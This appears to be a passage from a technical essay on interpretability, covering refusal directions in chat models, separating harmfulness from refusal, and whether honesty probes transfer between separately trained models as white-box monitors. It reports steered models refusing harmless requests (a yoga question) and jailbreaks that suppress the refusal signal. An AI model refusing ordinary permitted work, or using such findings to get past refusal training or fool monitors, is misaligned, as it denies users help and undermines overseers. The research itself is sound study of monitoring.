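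Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made refusal the standard example in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 openly available chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model separately, they computed candidate directions from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then chose one by its effect on refusal. Removing that direction made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model, when asked about the physical benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous.

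This is much stronger evidence than 13 accurate probes would be, because it shows that each direction affects what the model does. But each direction was found in a different model's activations, and using the same technique to find all 13 doesn't show that the models share a representation. For many pairs of models, we can't calculate the angle between the two directions because they have different numbers of dimensions. For example, the residual stream of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 5,120 numbers at each position, while that of the 1.5-billion-parameter version has 1,536.

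Each of the 13 models has a direction that controls refusal. This bears on whether their representations play a similar role in behaviour, which is one part of the claim that the models share a representation, but it doesn't test whether the representations correspond. We would see the same result if developers had all trained their models to decline in similar phrases but each model represented this behaviour differently. In fact, one of the study's two measures counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

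Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They use the name "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does, and they are unsure what it represents. It could represent harm or danger, or it may have no simple description.

### Several directions for one behaviour

Later work has qualified the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used numerical optimisation to search Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for directions that pass both tests. They found regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone is built from several directions at right angles to one another, and any mixture of them with positive weights also controls refusal. All the models they tested had cones with up to five dimensions, although the effect became less reliable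 as dimensions were added, particularly in small models.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles to each other can still interact. When they removed one direction, later layers expressed the other less strongly, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore count two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this stricter standard. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together affected refusal more than removing the difference-in-means direction. However, the searches for these directions all aimed at the same target replies, so the directions may be less distinct than they appear.

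If refusal occupies a region, a recipe that returns one vector picks a single point from it, which complicates any comparison between models. The vectors picked from two models might differ even if their regions correspond closely, or match even if the regions differ. A comparison would have to cover all the directions that control the behaviour.

Models also refuse for different reasons, such as a request being dangerous, beyond their abilities or too vague. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to those for missing abilities or unclear requests. Yet steering along each of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. Joad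 and colleagues attribute this to a common core of features that produces refusal, while features specific to each kind shape its style.

Directions derived from different kinds of refusal can have much the same effect on behaviour. A researcher who saw only that a direction makes the model refuse could not tell whether it came from refusals of dangerous requests or of impossible ones.

### The effect of the training method

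Nguyen and colleagues compared more closely related models than Arditi and colleagues did. They trained each of three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, to refuse harmful requests in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. The second also used example responses, but these included reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The three versions of a base model start from the same weights, so the angles between their refusal directions are meaningful, and the shared starting point should make those directions more similar.

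In all three families, training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and each method moved it differently. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave directions more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between these two directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near 0, so these two were still fairly close.

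The components that affected refusal also differed. Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures the effect. In the Llama model trained by imitation, the largest effect came from a single attention head, a component that moves information between token positions, and this head worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, and this block promoted refusal. In Qwen, a late feed-forward block strongly suppressed refusal after training with reasoning, while late blocks promoted it after the other two methods.

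These results call for caution. ORPO needs paired responses, so its training set differed in size and composition. The researchers kept the random seed fixed, so we do not know how much two runs of the same method would have differed. In Gemma, the ranking of components was unstable for two of the three methods when the prompts were resampled, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39. The three versions also behaved differently. On one collection of harmful prompts, some of them disguised, the attack success rates for Gemma were 31.0% after imitation, 7.9% after training with reasoning and 0% after ORPO. The study shows that a common starting point and the same general aim, refusing harmful requests, are not enough to give two models the same refusal direction, but because the versions behaved differently, it does not show that identical behaviour can rest on different mechanisms.

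### Refusing a request and judging it harmful

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of what a refusal direction represents. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the formatting between the instruction and the model's reply.

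Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal using prompts on which the model had made a mistake. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model had accepted were mostly closer to those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it had refused were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the formatting, the activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. Subtracting class means at each position gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, whose average cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

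Adding either direction was enough to make Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions. The refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Someone who looked only at refusals in Llama 3 could have concluded that both directions represent the same thing.

The researchers then designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it require opposite words. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, such as one about turning off the lights, the correct answer is "No".

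| Direction added to a harmless instruction | Effect on an ordinary request | Effect on the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | The model refuses more often | The answer tends to change from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | The model refuses more often | The answer generally stays "No" |

The harmfulness direction made the model refuse in one setting and answer affirmatively in the other. A changed judgment of the request can explain both effects, but a tendency to give negative replies cannot. The refusal direction made negative replies more likely in both settings. On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction moved the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

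The result for the refusal direction is less conclusive than the result for harmfulness. If adding the refusal direction made the request seem slightly more harmful but also strongly favoured the word "No", the second effect could hide the first. The test shows that refusal can increase without a visible change in judgment, but it does not rule out a small change. The harmfulness direction may also capture more than harmfulness, since the harmful and harmless prompts used to find it could also differ in topic or tone.

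The harmfulness and refusal signals also separated under some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse), which suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Prompts that used persuasion sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. In the yoga example, the added direction may therefore have made the model represent the question as dangerous, or it may have made the model start to refuse and then produce a reason that suited a refusal.

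A direction can therefore control refusal without encoding the reason for it. The same problem would arise with honesty. If adding a direction turned false answers into true ones, the direction might represent truth or a cautious style in which models tend to make fewer false claims. To tell which, researchers would need a task in which honesty and caution require different answers, as the question about harm separated judgment from refusal.

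### Why the best detector may be a poor control

The two-feature example from the discussion of spurious correlates shows that the best direction for detecting dishonesty can differ from the best direction for controlling it. Dishonest answers averaged 1 higher on dishonesty itself, x₁, and 3 higher on a correlate, x₂. The best probe had direction (1, 3) and ranked the answers almost perfectly. Suppose the model's later layers compute the answer using x₁ but not x₂.

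Adding the vector (1, 3) to an honest answer's activation raises x₁ by 1, the average difference in x₁ between honest and dishonest answers. Steering therefore works, although most of the added vector lies along a feature the model doesn't use. A vector along x₁ alone would have the same effect at less than a third of the length.

Removing the probe's direction changes x₁ to x₁ − (x₁ + 3x₂)/10, or 0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂. How much this matters depends on the data:

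| What the correlate does | Distance between classes on x₁ before removal | Distance after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the classes by 3, as in training | 1 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Carries no information | 1 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
| Separates the classes by 3 in the opposite direction | 1 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

On data like the training data, removing the direction erases the average difference on which the model's behaviour depends, so the direction seems necessary. The removal leaves this difference almost intact when the correlate carries no information, and increases it when the correlate reverses. Removing x₁ itself would reduce the difference to zero in all three cases. A direction can therefore detect well, steer successfully and pass a test of necessity on familiar data, and still be mostly a correlate. Tests of necessity, like tests of accuracy, therefore need varied data.

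Experiments on refusal also suggest that directions derived from class differences contain more than the model uses to refuse. Removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing a direction that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised for its effect on refusal lowered the score only to 51.4. Some of the loss may still come from suppressing refusal itself, since Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA covers subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, on which a model might well decline to answer.

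The best layer for an intervention is also uncertain, because two causal tests, patching and steering, gave different results for where refusal is easiest to control. Nguyen and colleagues ranked layers by the effect of patching and by the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the size of the activations. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering at the layers where patching had the greatest effect reduced the success rate of attacks by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 18.8 at the layers where the two kinds of prompt were furthest apart. Gemma's accuracy on general questions stayed stable. In the Qwen model trained by imitation, the reductions were 10.8 and 28.2 points, but steering at the more effective layers also made accuracy on general questions collapse, so damage to the model may account for part of the larger reduction.

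### Do causal features predict better on new data?

A defender of causal methods could reply that interventions help in choosing what a probe should read, even if they do not settle what a direction means. A feature that the model uses to produce a behaviour should still predict that behaviour when the data change, whereas a feature that is only correlated with it may not. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They predicted whether the model would answer correctly on five tasks, each with two kinds of altered input. One task was to decide whether a price lies between two bounds, and the alterations were a different currency format and added typing errors.

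The most successful method goes beyond probing by intervening on the model's activations. Earlier work had identified the intermediate quantities that a model computes in some of these tasks. For a new input, the method transplants the activation that carries such a quantity into runs on other inputs and checks whether the outputs change as they should. If they do, the model has probably computed the quantity correctly. This method did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. With the new currency format it scored 0.856, while an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt fell from 0.955 on familiar inputs to 0.627.

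A comparison between ordinary probes is more relevant to monitoring. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe at the locations of the causal quantities. Its AUROC averaged 0.78 over the 10 altered settings, against 0.71 for the probe on the last token. All of the gain came from three tasks, where the average rose from 0.70 to 0.81. Both probes averaged 0.74 on the other two tasks, a set of examination questions and an instruction-following task, possibly because the last token can itself be the location of a causal quantity.

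Some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but were poor predictors of whether it would be correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these quantities easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Such a feature would be useful for changing the output but not for monitoring whether it is correct.

The study supports the reply for tasks with a right answer and a mechanism that researchers already at least partly understand. Both are harder to find for honesty and harmfulness. The nearest evidence for them comes from Zhao and colleagues, who confirmed by intervention that the direction of the harmfulness signal affects the model's judgment and built a detector from that signal. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, on five kinds of difficult prompt in each of their three models.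 The detector was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons, equal in one and worse in three. It identified 75.0% of persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, against 17.8% for Llama Guard, but 53.5% of jailbreaks that place the request inside a prepared template, against 91.4% for Llama Guard.

These results make the harmfulness signal a promising monitor for the models in which Zhao and colleagues found it, but they do not show that the signal is accurate because of its causal role. The comparison is with a classifier that reads text, so the signal's advantage could come from access to the model's activations, which a probe chosen for accuracy alone would also have.

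## Why can a correct direction in one model mean nothing in another?

Suppose an honesty probe passes every check described so far. It detects honesty rather than a correlate, and interventions along its direction change the model's behaviour as expected. Its weights still only set how much to count the first number in an activation, the second number, and so on. The first number in another model's activations need not represent the same thing.

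### One computation in two sets of coordinates

At its final layer, a language model multiplies the activation h by an output matrix Λ, which gives a score to every token that could come next. Let R be a rotation and Rᵀ the rotation that undoes it. If we replace every h with h′ = Rh and replace Λ with ΛRᵀ, the scores stay the same:

ΛRᵀh′ = ΛRᵀRh = Λh

Suppose a representation has two dimensions, where x₁ measures dishonesty and x₂ measures the text's formality. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) outputs x₁. Rotating the representation by 90 degrees sends (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁), so the same probe then outputs −x₂, which depends on formality instead of dishonesty.

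| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for a dishonest answer | (2, 0.5) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Activation for an honest answer | (−2, 0.5) | (−0.5, −2) |
| Rows of the output matrix, for two tokens | (1, 1) and (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) and (−2, −1) |
| Token scores after the dishonest answer | 2.5 and −1 | 2.5 and −1 |
| Token scores after the honest answer | −1.5 and 3 | −1.5 and 3 |
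| Old probe (1, 0) on the dishonest and honest answers | 2 and −2 | −0.5 and −0.5 |
| Rotated probe (0, 1) on the dishonest and honest answers | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and −2 |

The token scores are identical, so nobody could tell the two models apart by their outputs. But in the rotated model the old probe measures formality with its sign reversed, and it gives both answers the same score. The information about dishonesty is now in the second coordinate, where a probe with weights Rw = (0, 1) detects it as well as before. If formality is unrelated to honesty, the old probe's AUROC falls to 0.5. A rotation by 180 degrees would reverse the sign of every score and turn an AUROC of 0.98 into 0.02. So if a frozen probe (one that nobody has refitted) fails in a second model, that is no evidence that the model lacks the representation.

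The same freedom exists throughout a transformer. *ARO* (2026) describes it as an exact symmetry, meaning that the model computes the same function if we rotate all the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream together. *QuaRot* (2024) uses such rotations to run models at four-bit precision. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the symmetry holds despite the model's nonlinear steps. In each block, the adjusted input matrix cancels the rotation before the nonlinear function acts, and the adjusted output matrix restores it afterwards. Many models also normalise activations between blocks with RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root-mean-square size, and rotation leaves that size unchanged. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which treats one direction differently from the rest, so engineers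 have to rewrite a LayerNorm model in an equivalent form before they can rotate it.

Training may still favour some axes over others. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) review mostly indirect evidence that individual neurons have a special status. One example is unusually large values that line up with single coordinates. Even if neurons do have this status, we would not know which coordinate of one model matches which coordinate of another, because shuffling the coordinates also leaves every output unchanged.

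### Different sizes, different layers and raw cosines

Separately trained models usually differ by more than a rotation. If their activations have different lengths, we cannot apply one model's probe to the other. Yet models of different widths can compute the same function, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows by widening a transformer's residual stream without changing the function it computes.

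Layers with the same number in two models may also do different work. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) matched a layer in a smaller model to the layer in a larger model of the same family whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 matched layer 33 of the 9-billion-parameter version, and layer 6 of GPT-2 small matched layer 10 of GPT-2 medium. A researcher who compared layer 20 in both Gemma models would probably be looking at different stages of processing.

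If two models have the same width, we can at least calculate the cosine between their honesty directions. To interpret it, we need to know the typical cosine between unrelated directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the squares of a unit vector's entries add up to 1, so they average 1/4,096. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one behaves like a single entry of a random unit vector, so its typical size is √(1/4,096) = 1/64, or about 0.016.

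We cannot tell from a raw cosine whether the honesty directions of two independently trained models mean the same thing if nobody has aligned the models' activation spaces. Unrelated directions would give a cosine of about 0.01, but so could the honesty directions of a model and a randomly rotated copy of itself. A cosine of 0.9 would be hard to explain by chance, and we might suspect that both models were derived from the same earlier model, but it would not show that the directions mean the same thing. We could rotate one model so that its honesty direction lay exactly along the other model's direction for honesty, for refusal or for French text, without changing any output. Cosines between versions of one base model, such as those that Nguyen and colleagues compared, are easier to interpret, although fine-tuning can also rotate directions.

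### What identical outputs would imply

Outputs limit how far two models' representations can differ, even though outputs do not determine a model's coordinates. Lee and Kondor begin by imagining two language models that give identical outputs on every input, although their architectures and weights may differ. Anything we can learn from one model's behaviour we can also learn from the other's, so an ideal probe in one should have a counterpart in the other.

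They prove that it does at the final layer. Let h(x) and h′(x) be the two models' final activations for an input x, and let Λ and Λ′ be their output matrices. The theorem has four conditions:

- Λ′h′(x) = Λh(x) for every input x in the comparison.
- The activations of both models have the same number of entries, d.
- The first model's activations span all d dimensions.
- Both output matrices have rank d, so any change to an activation changes at least one token's score.

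Under these conditions, there is exactly one invertible matrix G for which h′(x) = Gh(x) on every input, and Λ′ = ΛG⁻¹. The rotation R is a special case of G. The proof uses d tokens whose rows in the output matrix are linearly independent. Their scores give d equations for the d unknown entries of h′(x), so they determine h′(x). In the example above, (−0.5, 2) is the only activation in the rotated model that produces the scores 2.5 and −1. If the output layer also adds a constant to each token's score, the relation becomes the affine map h′(x) = Gh(x) + c.

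Without those constants, a probe with weights w in the first model has a counterpart in the second, with weights w′ = (G⁻¹)ᵀw, that gives every input the same score. If the first probe has an AUROC of 0.98, so does its counterpart.

Unlike a rotation, a general invertible map can change angles. Suppose G maps (x₁, x₂) in the first model to (x₁ + x₂, x₂) in the second, and that in the first model (1, 0) is both the probe's weights and the vector we add to steer the model. In the second model, the steering vector with the same effect is still (1, 0), but the probe with the same scores has weights (1, −1). The cosine between the steering vector and the probe's weights is therefore 1 in the first model and 0.71 in the second. So the angle between the direction that detects honesty and the direction that controls it can differ between models with identical outputs.

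### How close do the outputs have to be?

Independently trained models do not produce identical outputs, so the exact theorem does not apply to them, but Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the root-mean-square difference between the two models' token scores is at most ε, then some linear map predicts the second model's final activations from the first model's with a root-mean-square error of at most ε/σ. σ measures how strongly the second model's output matrix responds to the type of activation change that affects it least. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 if σ = 0.5 but 10 if σ = 0.01, which may be too loose to be useful.

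This version requires similar token scores, and similar probabilities are not enough. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose activations form clusters in different arrangements. As they lengthen the vectors in the output matrices, both models put nearly all the probability on the same answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, falls from 0.89 to 0.0001. Yet the average canonical correlation between the two sets of activations, which would be 1 if they were linearly related, never rises above 0.001. The models still score the unlikely answers differently, but those answers have too little probability to affect the divergence much. This is relevant to language models because often only a few tokens are plausible continuations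 of a text.

Nielsen and colleagues also found different arrangements in image classifiers that they trained with two-dimensional final activations. Two training runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one and between automobiles and horses in the other. The canonical correlation was 0.55. The divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so they show that models with similar performance can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical outputs can. In tests on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large language models may be more alike than these small classifiers.

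These results concern the final layer, whereas many honesty probes read layers nearer the middle, and this is the most important limit for monitoring. Nielsen and colleagues call the extension to earlier layers an open problem. Lee and Kondor suggest that the symmetries of middle layers may be weaker, richer or only approximate. Some of the other conditions are easier to relax. *All or None* (2024), for example, drops the requirement of equal widths by using a looser definition of equivalence. For an honesty probe at a middle layer, though, the theorems support a linear relation between models only as a reasonable hypothesis.

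### Comparing only what the probes can read

Two models' activations do not have to correspond completely for a probe to have a counterpart, because a probe ignores most of the activation it reads. Lee and Kondor build this into their account of what two models can share. Let H be the space of a model's activations, and let V be a set of linear probes together with all their weighted combinations. The probe-invisible subspace K(V) contains every change to an activation that leaves all the probes' scores as they were:

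K(V) = {k in H : w·k = 0 for every w in V}

In the probe-visible quotient, H/K(V), two activations count as the same if they differ only by a change that leaves every probe's score the same. With a single probe, the quotient is a line, and an activation's position on it is its score. With 11 probes in a model of width 4,096, at least 4,085 dimensions are invisible to the probes, and the quotient has at most 11 dimensions.

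Now take one set of probes in each of two models, with no redundant probes in either. If both sets can produce exactly the same scores on the same inputs, Lee and Kondor prove that the quotients correspond through an invertible linear map:

H₁/K(V₁) ≅ H₂/K(V₂)

This holds even for models of different widths, and at layers other than the final one. A probe can then transfer from one model to the other through the part of the activations that affects the probes' outputs.

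The theorem assumes, however, that the two sets of probes already agree, which is much of what a claim about shared values has to show. The quotients would also correspond if both sets tracked the same spurious correlate. The result also depends on which inputs we use. In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every round with an ally. On those rounds alone, a probe for the true bit in the first model and a probe for the prescribed answer in the second could give identical scores, and they would count as the same concept under the theorem. The quotient therefore describes well what we should compare, but the evidence that two models match has to come from experiments.

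### Maps that can match anything

Such experiments need a map between the models, and a map fitted in the wrong way can produce a false match. For any two nonzero directions, some invertible linear map carries one onto the other. In the worked example, the rotation carries the first model's dishonesty axis onto the coordinates that the formality axis has in the first model.

Suppose a researcher has an honesty probe w in model A and wants to show that it also works in model B. The researcher fits a matrix T that turns B's activations into A's coordinates, and chooses T so that the probe's scores match the honesty labels for B. Those scores are

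w·(Th′) = (Tᵀw)·h′

Suppose a researcher applies model A's honesty probe, w, to model B's activations through a linear map T, and fits T so that the probe predicts honesty labels in B. The result is an ordinary linear probe in B with weights Tᵀw. Because T is unconstrained, Tᵀw can be any vector, so the researcher has trained a new probe in B and would have reached the same accuracy by starting from A's direction for text in French. The result shows that honesty labels can be predicted from B's activations, but it provides no evidence that B's representation corresponds to A's.

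Even a map fitted without honesty labels can memorise its examples if it is large enough. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. If 4,096 prompts have linearly independent activations in B, some matrix maps them exactly onto any 4,096 activations in A. This holds even if the prompts are shuffled, so that B's activation for a recipe is paired with A's activation for a question about tax. A perfect fit on the examples used to choose the map is therefore no evidence of a real relation between the models, which can only be tested on new inputs.

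Nonlinear maps are even riskier. Sutter and colleagues study maps between a network and an algorithm it supposedly implements. They test a map by swapping internal values between inputs and checking that the outputs change as they would in the algorithm. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, the task was to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, even though these untrained models could not do the task.

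Even linear maps can mislead when researchers fit them to produce a particular effect. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English language model with a neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. No later part of the model uses this neuron. A second direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the two into a single feature halfway between them. Swapping that feature between a sentence about a man and one about a woman also shifts the activation along the second direction, so gender appears to control whether the model writes "is" or "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found such spurious features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. A successful intervention is therefore weaker evidence of a shared role if researchers fitted the map to make that intervention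 succeed.

### Fitting a map without value labels

To avoid these problems, researchers can run the same text, without labels for honesty or any other concept, through both models and fit the map to predict one model's activations from the other's. Chen and colleagues do this by fitting one affine map in each direction, minimising the squared error plus a penalty for the two maps failing to undo each other.

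A common alternative is to run the first half of one model, map its activations into the second half of another, and adjust the map until the combined model performs a task well. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that this procedure can rate a layer as more similar to a different layer than to itself. The fitted maps produced activations far from those the second model normally computes. Directly matching activations avoided this, but according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), it doesn't account for which directions the later layers use. A map could reproduce most of the variation in the activations and still lose a direction that accounts for little of it but matters a great deal for honesty.

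If researchers fit the map by ordinary least squares, carrying model A's probe across it gives the same result as training a linear probe in model B to predict the scores of A's probe on the unlabelled text. If the new probe works on new inputs, then B's activations contain, in linear form, much of the information that A's probe detects. This is evidence of correspondence that a probe trained on labels in B would not provide. But if A's probe detects an instruction to lie, its copy in B will probably detect the instruction too.

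Researchers must choose the map between models without using honesty labels, just as they must fit it without them. If they try thirty pairs of layers and keep the pair on which the honesty probe does best, they have used the labels to choose the map. They should also test the map on concepts that played no part in choosing the text, the layers or the settings. A map that transfers only the honesty probe, after many attempts to make it do so, is less convincing than one that also transfers probes for a dozen such concepts.

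### Ten accurate probes

Researchers could instead skip the map and fit a new probe in each model, as in the earlier case of ten probes that all reached 0.98. Rotations between models then don't matter, because each probe is fitted to its own model's coordinates, but the probes may still detect different properties.

Suppose dishonest answers differ from honest ones by three standard deviations on each of two correlates, the pressure in the prompt and the wording of the answer, and that the correlates vary independently within each class. The probe in model A measures the pressure, and the probe in model B measures the wording. Each has an AUROC of Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. If half the answers are dishonest, the correlation between the two probes' scores is 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. This seemingly substantial agreement comes entirely from the difference between the classes, because the correlation is zero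 within each class.

Probe scores can be compared across models without a map between their activations. If two probes' scores rise and fall together within each class, the probes probably detect something in common. That may still be a correlate of honesty, particularly if all ten probes learned from the same labelled examples. A flaw in those examples would affect all ten results, so they would not be independent evidence about honesty.

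## Can a probe be carried to a separately trained model?

Researchers can test whether two models' representations correspond by training a probe on one model, the source, and applying it unchanged to another, the target. They first have to relate the two models' activations, which they can do with unlabelled text. If the probe then predicts the same property in the target, it does so without having been trained on labels from the target. Researchers still need those labels to measure its accuracy.

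### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in a 2024 position paper, gives some reason to expect that a probe can be carried to a separately trained model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) summarises it as the conjecture that increasingly capable models converge on a common geometry, in which examples related by the same concepts have similar patterns of similarity and difference. For example, two models might both place a bread recipe close to a cake recipe and far from a tax form, even though their coordinates don't match.

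The hypothesis is about how models arrange examples. If it is true, many features of one model probably have counterparts in others, including spurious correlates. It doesn't imply that models use these features in the same way, or that they prefer honest answers to dishonest ones.

Moschella and colleagues (2023) found support for the hypothesis in encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector. They described each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, and parts of a classifier trained on one network's descriptions also worked with networks that had different starting weights or architectures. Nielsen and colleagues constructed models that give nearly the same probabilities but arrange their activations quite differently, which counts against any simple version of the hypothesis. Their models show that such differences are possible, but not that they are usual in large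 language models.

### What the target has to supply

Researchers have three main ways to relate the activations of a source and a target:

| Method | What it compares | What the target supplies | What researchers fit for each new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching | Whole activations | Activations on unlabelled texts that the source has also processed | A map between the two models |
| Anchor-relative representation | Angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors | Activations on the unlabelled anchors | Nothing |
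| Alignment of the probe-visible part | Only what a set of source probes can read | Activations on unlabelled texts that the source has also processed | A map onto the coordinates that the source probes read |

All three need access to the target's activations, both during this preparation and whenever the monitor runs. A company could therefore use them on its own models or on openly available ones, but not on a model it can reach only through a chat window.

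### Stitching within and across families

Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models in three families. To test a map, they ran text through the early layers of one model, applied the map to the activations, and finished the computation in the other model. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the token that comes next.

| Models | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Start in the smaller, finish in the larger | Start in the larger, finish in the smaller |
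|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

When the computation started in GPT-2 small and finished in GPT-2 medium, the combination predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small alone, so the map kept most of what the smaller model had computed. Every other combination did worse than either of its models. The maps capture a real relation between the two models' activations, since an arbitrary map would give the second model meaningless activations. But they also lose information that matters for prediction.

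A probe may not need the lost information. Chen and colleagues trained probes in the smaller Pythia model, then mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's coordinates and applied the probes to them. Averaged over eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained in the larger model.

Results varied more for steering vectors that make Gemma 2 reply in a particular language. Some of these vectors worked almost as well in the other Gemma model as vectors computed there, others had almost no effect, and few fell in between. A map can therefore transfer some directions well but not others, so a developer could not infer from good average results for other properties whether an honesty direction would transfer.

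The models in each of these pairs share a developer and training data, which should favour transfer. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested 42 pairings of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, counting each direction separately. They reconstruct each source layer from a weighted mixture of the target's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt, then use a projection and a small neural network to convert the mixture into the source's coordinates. Most earlier methods match each layer to a single layer in the other model, often the one at the same relative depth. Sudakov and colleagues trained their maps on about a thousand unlabelled conversations.

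The mixtures usually drew on a band of neighbouring layers, and reconstruction was much worse when the researchers kept only the layer with the largest weight. A layer in one model may therefore have no single counterpart in another, which is a problem for any comparison that starts by choosing one layer from each.

The method's advantage was smaller when it transferred a probe that predicts whether a model will answer a trivia question incorrectly. The AUROC was between 0.658 and 0.693, depending on the models' relative sizes, compared with 0.646 to 0.664 when the same method matched layers by relative depth. The gain was only 0.004 when the method mapped a larger model's activations into a smaller model. Because the map is nonlinear, even a high AUROC would not show that the property lies along a corresponding direction in the target model.

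### Angles to shared anchors

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map. They run the same anchors through every model and describe each new activation by its angular distance to the activation of each anchor:

s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|))

Here |u| is the length of u. Suppose an activation is (2, 0) and two anchors have activations (1, 1) and (0, 1). The activation makes angles of 45 and 90 degrees with the anchors, so its anchor-relative representation is (45, 90). Rotating the model's coordinates by 90 degrees turns the activation into (0, 2) and the anchors into (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), but the angles stay the same. A probe that takes these angles as input therefore gives the same score before and after the rotation.

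The method does not cancel every change of coordinates that leaves a model's outputs unchanged. If we instead map (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₂), the angles become about 27 and 45 degrees. Models with identical outputs can differ by such a map at the final layer, so an anchored probe may not transfer between them. When it does transfer, the models' representations are more alike than the affine theorem requires.

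Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all of a model's layers into one vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to choose layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. They do not rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations have more influence on the angles. With 300 anchors, every model has 300 numbers per example, whatever its width or depth, and the probe has one weight for each anchor.

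They tested the method on three kinds of task:

- In the trivia task, the model answers multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, SciQ and MMLU. One probe predicts which option the model will choose, and another predicts which option is correct. Both read the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and use 300 anchors.
- In the safety task, the model responds to prompts from two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard 3 labels each response safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts the label from activations during the response, using 600 anchors.
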